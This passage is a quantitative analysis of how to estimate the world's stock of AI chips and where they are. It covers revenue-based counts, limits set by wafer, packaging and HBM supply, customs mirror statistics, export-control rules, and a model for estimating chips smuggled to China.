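Timing errors do the least harm, because they disappear from the running total within months. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin chips by October 2026 but had recorded no revenue from them in the quarter to July, so a count based on its latest accounts included none. Nvidia's quarters also end a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI assumes that sales were even within each quarter, which puts about 200,000 B200s in the last months of 2024. If deliveries of the new chip were still speeding up, some of those belong in January 2025. Timing errors are worst when one generation of chips replaces another, and they show up as a mismatch with the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* dates parts to the quarter in which manufacturers used them, which is before the chips are sold.

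Selling chips in complete servers inflates the revenue per chip. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server sold for 38 per cent more than the chips alone. Nvidia sells only some of its chips this way, and Epoch AI thinks the extra parts came to less than a tenth of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's figure for Hopper revenue looks too high for the known number of chips. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's accounts gives about $126 billion. Rounding may explain part of the gap, as may servers and sales of a less powerful chip, the L40, which Epoch AI counts as zero.

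Chip prices also change over time. Epoch AI's midpoint price for the H100 and H200 falls from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, so using the 2023 price for 2025 would undercount the chips sold that year by a sixth. Blackwell's price rose, since the upgraded B300 costs perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more than the B200. An outdated price can go unnoticed for years unless the company states how many units it has sold, and the error grows with every quarter's sales.

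Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Out of a total of 20 million H100e, that could be almost 2 million. Meta says it has installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, though most are probably old models, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. Microsoft and several start-ups also make AI chips and disclose little about them. A large omission should show up as memory or packaging capacity that known chips don't account for.

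Errors are hardest to detect when analysts share sources. SemiAnalysis alone supplies Epoch AI with prices for Nvidia's chips, the growth of Trainium production and most of the Huawei estimate, so one mistake there could affect the figures for three designers. Agreement between estimates may also be circular. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Epoch AI's count for that year is 963,000, but Epoch AI used the same report to set the H20's price. ChinaTalk's H20 count is exactly the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, so it isn't independent confirmation of them. A count based on wafers or memory can expose a mistake in these figures only if its own inputs come from other sources.

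## Checking output against wafers, packaging and memory

Estimating chip output from the supply of parts (processor dies, HBM and advanced packaging) avoids guessing what Nvidia charged its customers. The supply of parts also sets an upper limit on the number of chips, which revenue can't do. If sales figures imply more chips than could be made from the available parts, they are wrong.

### Dies per wafer

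Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so some silicon at the rim goes to waste. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, a common approximation is

**Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)**

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. On a 300-millimetre wafer the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

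Some of the 63 will have defects, and a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

**Yield = exp(−A × D)**

where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, the yield is exp(−0.814), or 44 per cent, which leaves about 28 flawless dies. The answer depends heavily on D: 0.05 would give 42 flawless dies and 0.2 only 12. The model is also a little harsh on big dies, because real defects tend to cluster and so spoil fewer dies than scattered ones would.

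Nvidia can still sell dies with some defects, however. The H100's die has 144 processing units, and the main server version uses only 132 of them, so Nvidia can switch off up to 12 damaged units and sell the chip as normal. A defect in circuitry that has no spare still ruins the die. If such circuitry filled half the die, only defects in that half would matter, and the yield would rise to exp(−0.407), or 67 per cent, giving 42 usable dies per wafer instead of 28. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85 per cent, which for the H100 means 32 to 54 dies per wafer. Even with an exact count of the wafers TSMC had finished for Nvidia, the number of chips would be uncertain by a factor of 1.7.

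### The scarcest part sets the limit

A finished chip needs all its parts at once, so output cannot exceed what the scarcest of them allows:

**Chips ≤ the smallest of: usable dies ÷ dies per chip; packaging slots; HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip**

A packaging slot is room for one chip on a packaging wafer. Each figure also needs a small deduction for failed packages.

Nvidia's B300 made up 63 per cent of the company's AI chip sales by late 2025. It has two dies, each about as large as the H100's, and eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM. Suppose every supplier had devoted all of 2026 to this chip.

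The dies come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished 576,000 wafers on these processes in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 2.3 million a year.

The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce collects press reports of packaging capacity. Its *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) puts TSMC's capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 130,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily, TSMC could process about 1.23 million wafers in 2026. Epoch AI estimates how many packages fit on a wafer from the layout of the dies and memory stacks. By this method, a B300 covers roughly 57 by 52 millimetres, and about 16 fit on a wafer. According to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026), about 98 per cent of packages work.

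For memory, TrendForce (2025) forecast that HBM shipments would pass 30 billion gigabits in 2026. That is 3.75 billion gigabytes, or 104 million stacks of the size the B300 uses.

| Part | Supply in 2026 | Needed for one B300 | Most B300s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre wafers | 2.3 million | 2 dies, at 28 to 54 per wafer | 32–61 million |
| TSMC packaging wafers | 1.23 million | 1 slot, at 16 per wafer | 19 million |
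| HBM | 104 million stacks | 8 stacks | 13 million |

Memory is the tightest constraint, limiting output to 13 million chips, or about 32 million H100e. The growth rate used to project sales of 22 million H100e for the first nine months of 2026 gives about 33 million for the full year, roughly equal to the memory limit.

The ceiling depends on the product mix, though, which was also a major problem for the revenue method. A B300 carries 115 gigabytes of memory per H100e of computing power and an H100 only 80, so the same memory would support about 46 million H100e if it all went into H100s.

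The memory forecast also dates from May 2025. SK Hynix cites a Bank of America estimate of $54.6 billion for the 2026 HBM market. That would buy 2.7 to 5.5 billion gigabytes at the $10 to $20 per gigabyte that Epoch AI considers normal, and TrendForce's figure is near the middle of that range. But Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 come to $16.3 billion for Samsung and SK Hynix alone, well above a quarter of Bank of America's total for the year. Either the companies shipped more memory than forecast or they charged more for it, and we can't tell which from revenue.

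The packaging market also suggests that the forecast may be too low. If memory had limited output to 13 million chips, TSMC should have had spare packaging capacity, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described that capacity as still strained in late October 2026. Larger packages and chips with less memory could also explain the shortage.

The rule is useful for testing rumours. TrendForce relays a report that Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's packaging wafers for 2026. If Nvidia used them all for B300s, it would make about 13 million chips and need nearly all the HBM in the forecast, up from a 69 per cent share of HBM in 2025. Such a reservation is better evidence of Nvidia's hopes for production than of its actual output.

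### Epoch AI's components dataset

In May 2026 Epoch AI released a dataset that makes this comparison for chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the dataset.

On the supply side, Epoch AI derives logic wafers from TSMC's revenue and scales them up by assuming that TSMC has 85 to 95 per cent of world capacity. For 2025 this gives about 3.8 million wafers in the 3- and 5-nanometre families. SemiAnalysis's separate counts of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers are 4 to 12 per cent lower, depending on the quarter. For packaging, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between reported year-end capacities. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's statements that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It splits those totals into quarters by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by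 that supplier's market share.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI multiplies its own estimates of chip sales by the parts each chip contains, allowing for yield. It then dates the parts earlier than the sale, by ten weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for packaging and memory. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, it assigns ten thirteenths of the wafers for one quarter's sales to the quarter before. For packaging and memory, it uses two thirds.

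The count also has to include unsold chips. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 show $21.4 billion of inventory, of which Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent to AI chips. Accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, so dividing that value by the production cost per chip gives the number of chips. The 700,000 unsold H200s, at $3,480 each, account for $2.4 billion of the $8.8 billion in finished goods. Another $8.8 billion was still in production, and Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of those chips had reached packaging and so had already used memory.

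These production costs can be checked against Nvidia's write-off of $1.9 billion of H20 chips after the United States blocked their sale in April 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated production cost per chip, that amounts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in independent reports of how many were left unsold.

Google and Amazon are harder to assess because their manufacturing partners hold the unfinished chips. Epoch AI projects Amazon's output for early 2026 from the 2025 trend and Google's from Broadcom's revenue forecast. It thinks it probably understates how many parts both companies used.

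| Part | World supply in 2025 | Nvidia's share | Share of all four designers | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.8 million | 7% | 10% | 90% |
| CoWoS wafers | about 640,000 | 59% | 87% | 13% |
| HBM | $35 billion | 69% | 90% | 10% |

The shares depend on the assumptions. Epoch AI assumed a logic lag of 16 weeks when it calculated the earlier figures of 12 per cent for logic and over 90 per cent for packaging. A longer lag would match the same chips with an earlier period, when TSMC was making fewer wafers, so the logic share would be higher.

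### Agreement and conflict with the sales count

The demand estimates are based on the sales estimates, so they can't independently confirm them. Comparing demand with supply can still reveal an overcount, because too many chips would need more parts than existed. In Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs, the four designers' demand for 2025 exceeded the packaging supply in almost none of the runs and the HBM supply in about 5 per cent. The sales count therefore passes this check, and it could have been about 11 per cent higher before the chips needed more HBM than was available.

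That margin could account for the difference between Nvidia's own Blackwell total and Epoch AI's estimate, which is 460,000 chips lower. At $15 per gigabyte, the extra 460,000 chips would need $1.3 to $2.0 billion of HBM, depending on the chip model, and about 30,000 packaging wafers. About $3.5 billion of HBM and 80,000 wafers were left over in 2025, so Nvidia's total is physically possible, though this doesn't show that it is correct. Most of the extra chips would have to have been packaged after March, because the four designers were already using 99 per cent of packaging capacity in the first quarter.

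Estimates from outside analysts who use supply-chain information are a better test. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000, and that AMD used 52,000 in 2025, against 55,000. Their estimates for Google differ more. JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers for Broadcom in 2025, 19 per cent more than Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs, though JP Morgan's number may include chips that Broadcom made for Meta. For memory, TrendForce puts Amazon's share of the HBM market at 8 per cent and Epoch AI puts it at 6. If TrendForce is right, Amazon either made about a third more chips than Epoch AI counted or was stockpiling memory.

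These checks are less independent than they seem. Epoch AI cites the website SemiWiki to support its estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of packaging, but SemiWiki is also one of its main sources for total packaging capacity. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell where its figures come from.

The parts that the four designers didn't use may be the most informative result. In the last quarter of 2024, 36 per cent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, was unaccounted for. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that December, just before American restrictions on HBM took effect. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 to $1.7 billion, which would explain more than half of that amount. The unaccounted-for share fell to 15 per cent in the following quarter. A count of finished chips from American designers would have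 missed the stockpile. But the unaccounted-for share also includes idle capacity, use by smaller designers and error, so Epoch AI treats it as a rough signal.

### Which part gives the best ceiling

The best ceiling on AI chip production comes from the component whose supply those chips use most fully. In late 2024 that was packaging, when the four designers took 98 per cent of capacity but only 64 per cent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, while Nvidia moved to chips with far more memory. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers took 84 per cent of packaging capacity and 97 per cent of HBM. Memory was still short in June 2026, when Micron could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand, according to The Next Web (2026).

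Another advantage of HBM is that memory makers sell working stacks, so an estimator who knows their shipments can ignore factory yield. The $3.5 billion left over in 2025 would have bought about 230 million gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, enough for B300s totaling 2 million H100e, or for 3 million H100s. Leaving older stockpiles aside, that limits how much computing power could be missing from the 2025 sales count. The limit does not cover AI chips that use ordinary graphics memory or Chinese-made HBM.

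Packaging is the better choice for anyone who can see factory records, because wafers are physical units that can be converted into chips without using a price. Uncertainty about packaging yield has little effect, since a yield of 95 per cent instead of 98 changes the count by 3 per cent. Outsiders, however, have to rely on estimates of capacity, which vary widely. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, projected 88,000 wafers a month at TSMC by the end of 2026, while later reports go up to 140,000. Over the year, the difference comes to about 310,000 wafers, or 5 million B300s.

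TSMC's records are also becoming less complete, so a ceiling based on them alone will miss more chips each year. In *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), TrendForce expects other packaging companies to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Some chip designers plan to send finished wafers from TSMC straight to the Taiwanese packagers ASE and SPIL, which would do all the packaging. Wang reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026) that Intel's rival technology, EMIB, came up when TSMC presented its results in July.

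The supply of logic wafers is a poor upper bound on AI chip output because phones, computers and other products use about 90 per cent of them. AI chip designers can outbid those customers, so AI chip output can grow even when factories are full. The bound should tighten somewhat as Nvidia moves to the 3-nanometre process with Rubin, but the supply of 3-nanometre wafers is growing too. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) projects that capacity will grow by more than 40 per cent in a year.

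HBM also shares its production lines with other products. SK Hynix moved some capacity from its newest HBM to ordinary memory in 2026, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), and a company could do the reverse. A gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory, and TrendForce (2025) cites a forecast of 40 billion gigabytes for total capacity in 2026. Converting every line would in theory give 10 billion gigabytes of HBM, enough for 35 million B300s. Nobody could do that within a year, because stacking needs its own equipment and customers take months to approve a new supplier. Still, a ceiling based on potential HBM output is nearly three times as high as one based on expected shipments.

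Stockpiles make one year's supply a less reliable limit on that year's chip production, because a company can use this year's memory in next year's chips. The 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China would supply 1.75 million chips with four stacks each, and a limit based on 2025 shipments would omit them all. An estimator can avoid this by adding up several years, which counts the parts regardless of when the factory used them. Cumulative totals also remove most of the error from the assumed lags, which is why Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

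## Assigning chips to countries from ownership and trade records

Analysts can divide world sales among countries by working out who bought the chips or by using customs records of the servers that crossed each border. Ownership records cover most of the world's stock but rarely show where the chips are. Customs records show the countries involved, though usually with only the dollar value of the trade.

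### From sales to owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset divides the world's AI chip sales among large companies and a few groups of smaller buyers. Some designers' chips are easy to assign. Up to the end of 2025, it assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Ascend chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and often sells to them through server makers.

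Nvidia regularly tells investors that about half its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, but the group it describes changes. In most quarters it refers to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter to January 2026 it referred to "hyperscalers", which also includes Meta. Meta accounts for about 13 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so confusing the two groups would cause a large error.

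Epoch AI splits that revenue between companies using financial analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's capital spending. The analysts estimated Meta's share at 11 per cent for 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which seemed unlikely while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI therefore raised the share to 13 per cent for 2025.

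The largest buyers also pay less per chip. If they account for a share h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they receive is higher than their share of revenue implies by a factor of

**(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

With h at a half and d at 5 to 10 per cent, the correction is 3 to 6 per cent.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, discloses unusually good data. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The additions averaged 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the server and other computing equipment. For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted each quarter's increase into chips, assuming about 2,100 to 2,300 watts for each Blackwell. After adding chips that were probably awaiting installation, it estimated that CoreWeave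 had 852,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. That narrow interval depends on the assumption that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American companies own about 60 per cent of Nvidia's computing power and that xAI owns at least 3 per cent. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. Roughly a quarter of the total belongs to other owners, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of this share. Smaller cloud companies may own most of it. Epoch AI calculates the group it calls "Other" by subtraction, so an error in any named company's figure also causes an error in "Other". In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips, an error that had inflated "Other" by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent of the world total.

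### From owners to locations

The dataset does not cover chip locations, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and American companies could have many chips abroad. The five biggest owners had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting chips from all designers. If a tenth of those were outside the United States, they would total 1.4 million H100e, not far below ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for all chips inside China.

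Data on individual sites can locate some of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, and that a single campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 installed by September. About half of the chips Oracle bought were therefore probably in the United States, and the rest could be anywhere that Oracle operates. Epoch AI's records of large data centres cover only a minority of the world's stock of chips.

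Nvidia also reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, but this is a poor guide to where the chips are. About 20 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Many of these were presumably server makers, because Nvidia attributed 76 per cent of their data-centre purchases to final customers in the United States and Europe.

China's lawful purchases are easier to assign, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for that market. Epoch AI estimates, mainly from sales of these models, that China has officially bought about 400,000 H100e from Nvidia since 2022. The assumption that all chips of these models went to China is slightly wrong, because Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere. At $11,400 each, that is about 44,000 chips, or less than 7,000 H100e. The method works less well for models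 that Nvidia sells worldwide, such as the H200, which the United States now allows approved Chinese companies to buy.

### Comparing two countries' customs records

When a server crosses a border, the exporter declares it to one customs office and the importer declares it to another. Mirror statistics compare the two sets of records. If the importing country records much more than the exporting country does, some goods may have left without an honest declaration.

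*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could easily produce this gap, because smugglers have to hide shipments from officials who might stop them leaving Malaysia but have less to fear on arrival, since China does not ban the sale of chips covered by American export controls. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of eight-chip H100 servers at about $300,000 each, it would buy about 85,000 chips. That is well below the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives as its central estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025.

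The gap for Taiwan is larger still. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. They explain that China records the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records the country to which it ships them. This difference alone can open a gap without anyone breaking the law:

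| A server's journey to China | Place that records an export to China | Origin that China records |
|---|---|---|
| Made in Taiwan and shipped directly | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Made in Taiwan and lawfully resold through Malaysia | Malaysia | Taiwan |
| Made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia | None | Taiwan |
| Assembled in Malaysia and lawfully resold through Singapore | Singapore | Malaysia |
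| Assembled in Malaysia and smuggled out | None | Malaysia |

A shipment lawfully resold through Malaysia adds as much to Taiwan's gap as a smuggled one. The factor of 75 therefore shows that Taiwanese servers reach China indirectly, but not that the trade is illegal.

The Malaysian gap is harder to explain this way. Taiwanese servers that pass through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so the $3.8 billion should consist of servers assembled in Malaysia. These servers could still have travelled lawfully through Singapore or Hong Kong. An analyst could test this by checking whether Singapore and Hong Kong recorded enough exports of Malaysian servers to China to account for the gap.

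Differences in valuation are too small to explain the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these add only a few per cent. A middleman's markup could add more, but it would have to be more than sixfold to explain the whole gap.

Broad tariff codes are a more serious problem. Tom's Hardware points out that heading 8471, under which Taiwan publishes its computer exports, covers everything from cheap notebooks to Nvidia's most expensive servers. Narrower codes for servers still combine AI machines with the ordinary servers that China can import freely. A gap also appears if the two customs offices put the same machine under different codes.

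### What the price per server adds

Nanos and colleagues try to separate AI servers from ordinary ones using the average price per unit, which they get by dividing the value of the trade by the number of units. For servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, that average is $350,000 to $450,000, and it rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers usually cost far less. An eight-chip Blackwell server would cost about $410,000, based on Epoch AI's chip price plus the 38 per cent markup estimated for H100 servers.

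The $400,000 average is good evidence that AI servers make up most of the value, even if many of the units are ordinary servers. Suppose half the units were ordinary servers at $10,000 each. The other half would then have to average $790,000, and the ordinary servers would account for about 1 per cent of the value. Nanos and colleagues also note that the average is higher than for servers going to the United States. That suggests AI servers made up a larger share of the shipments to China, but it doesn't show which country received more of them.

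However, price can't show whether a server was smuggled, because lawful imports look the same in the price data. For example, several Chinese internet companies each lawfully obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, after Beijing allowed some in. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about $500 million per company.

Converting the value of the trade into chips introduces another large error. Nanos and colleagues valued the trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. If all of that was spent on Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it bought 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100e. But prices inside China are much higher. Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) that sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $850,000, for an eight-chip H200 server in October. If importers declared H200 servers at that price, the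 $11 billion bought only about 100,000 H100e.

SemiAnalysis sells the chip and trade data behind this argument and promotes those products in the article, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they reveal something important. The customs figures are public, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But outsiders can't reproduce the article's larger claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, because it also draws on private sources.

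Records of individual shipments avoid some of these problems because they can include the product and the companies involved. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. It says its findings almost certainly understate the amount diverted. Such a search gives better evidence about particular shipments than mirror statistics do, but can't give a national total.

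### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. The United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was refusing large-scale imports to the mainland because it did not want to depend more on American technology. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so the stockpile would raise ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China by a third. The number comes from two anonymous sources, and neither Nvidia nor the Hong Kong government responded to Reuters.

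Hong Kong is Chinese territory but has its own customs system, so a count based on imports to the mainland would omit chips held there, while a count by location would include them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported in August that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not power them. At the 1,472 watts per chip that CoreWeave uses, 600,000 chips would need nearly 900 megawatts, more than CoreWeave's total capacity at the end of 2025.

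An estimate of the computing power China is using should therefore exclude the stockpile, but a count for an arms-control agreement should include it, like other chips in storage, because Beijing could release the chips at any time.

An estimator could also count chips in the stockpile twice or miss them altogether. Some may be among the 700,000 unsold H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025. Sales figures don't include chips that Nvidia still owns, but they do include any it has delivered to customers, so adding the stockpile separately would count the delivered chips twice.

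### Chips rented from abroad

Customs offices don't record who uses a rented chip, and Epoch AI's owners dataset assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Estimates of rented computing power therefore depend on reported contracts and on calculating how much capacity is left after other customers' use.

ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e has a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives much wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million. It takes the computing power left over after American AI labs have rented theirs and estimates how much of it Chinese companies could be using. The upper bound equals 45 per cent of all the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so it mostly reflects how little anyone knows about cloud customers. According to the analysis, a figure near 670,000 is more likely if press reports are accurate. But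 reporters do not learn of every contract, so the true figure could easily be higher.

ChinaTalk also tried to check its total by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. This gave about 2.8 million H100e, against about 2.7 million from adding up the supply, including rented chips. The match is weak support because the person who estimated demand already knew the supply total and acknowledged relying on more guesswork. The demand estimate also doesn't show where the chips are. Subtracting the 1.8 million inside China leaves 1 million abroad, but a 20 per cent error in the demand estimate in either direction would put that remainder anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 million.

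### Records under the American rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, is about to collect better data on rented chips. In May, BIS (2026) explained that American rules already required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November extends licensing to data centres that rent computing power to such companies. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments.

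Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence under the rule if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the speed measure in American export rules. That is about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports. Their applications could give BIS its first systematic list of data centres that rent to Chinese companies on a large scale.

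The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion a risk there. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. Together, the licences and reports should record every lawful new shipment of these chips to the five countries. If the reports include quantities and addresses, they will also help locate chips that American cloud companies own abroad, which the owners dataset can't do.

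These records will still have gaps. The reporting duty does not cover chips that reached the five countries before November, and the rule mostly does not cover Chinese designs such as Huawei's. A cloud company could also avoid needing a licence by keeping its Chinese customers at separate sites, each below the threshold. A hundred unconnected sites with 750 H100s each would provide 75,000 H100e. Some operators may hesitate to apply for a licence because, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule's position on whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal is open to dispute.

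A licence also only permits a shipment, as the chips in Hong Kong show, so BIS would need delivery records to turn approvals into a count. Outside researchers will probably see little of this data unless BIS publishes totals, because American law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

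## Estimating smuggled and diverted chips

Sales records list smuggled chips under the wrong country, so an estimator has to subtract them from one country's total and add them to another's without having observed the shipments. The usual method is to collect known cases and scale them up to account for undetected ones.

Epoch AI published the most detailed model of this kind in April 2026. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Both can be right, because 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's stock but a third of China's. Replacing ChinaTalk's lower figure with Epoch AI's raises the total for chips inside China from 1.8 million to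 2.0 million H100e. Varying only the smuggling estimate across its 90% interval gives a total between 1.7 million and 3.0 million.

### Scaling up the known cases

Smugglers have to divert chips from the lawful supply chain and then sell them to buyers in China. Epoch AI estimates the flow at each step separately and combines the results. For diversion, it lists allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed.

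| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, an American server maker | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Some allegations are false or exaggerated, and some diverted chips never reached China, so the total needs reducing. It then needs increasing to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

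**Smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that arrived × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate**

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that has been detected. If it is 25 per cent, total smuggling is four times the detected amount.

Epoch AI gives each input a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, but using the middle values gives a similar result. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints are 106,000 and 55,500 H100e. Adding the smaller cases brings the total to about 191,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for the accuracy of reports is 80 per cent, which reduces the total to 153,000. The table shows this figure divided by several detection rates, and the effect of the Megaspeed assumption.

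| Detection rate | No Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 434,000 | 612,000 | 790,000 |
| 60% | 181,000 | 255,000 | 329,000 |
| 80% | 136,000 | 191,000 | 247,000 |

Epoch AI's diversion-side estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the middle column, varying only the detection rate produces nearly the same range. The detection rate changes the estimate by a factor of eight, while fully resolving the Megaspeed question would change it by a factor of less than two.

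Epoch AI gives this input a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The medians are almost the same (25 and 24.5 per cent), so the central estimate would barely change, but using the footnote's range would raise the lowest plausible total in the middle column by a third.

Epoch AI bases its median on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also leaves financial records. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments, so they may detect far more chips than they intercept. The comparison is still rough. If the rates for tax evasion and fraud are shares of offenders caught, they may be too low for a share of chips, because a scheme that moves 80,000 chips is harder to hide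 than one that moves 60 chips. If 60 per cent of the volume in very large schemes has been detected but only 10 per cent in small ones, the same evidence gives a total of about 455,000 H100e, more than half of it from small smugglers.

The rate also changes with how much effort goes into looking for smuggling. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count seventeen people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. More charges could mean either more smuggling or better policing.

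Researchers could measure the detection rate if two independent searches covered the same trade. For example, if journalists working independently had found half of the cases that prosecutors found, they would probably be finding about half of all similar cases. Five cases appear on both Epoch AI's diversion list and its resale list, but only because the original sources described both ends of each deal, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many cases both searches missed.

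### Counting sellers in China

Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. The resale side of Epoch AI's model relies on this openness, multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Both inputs for 2024 come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

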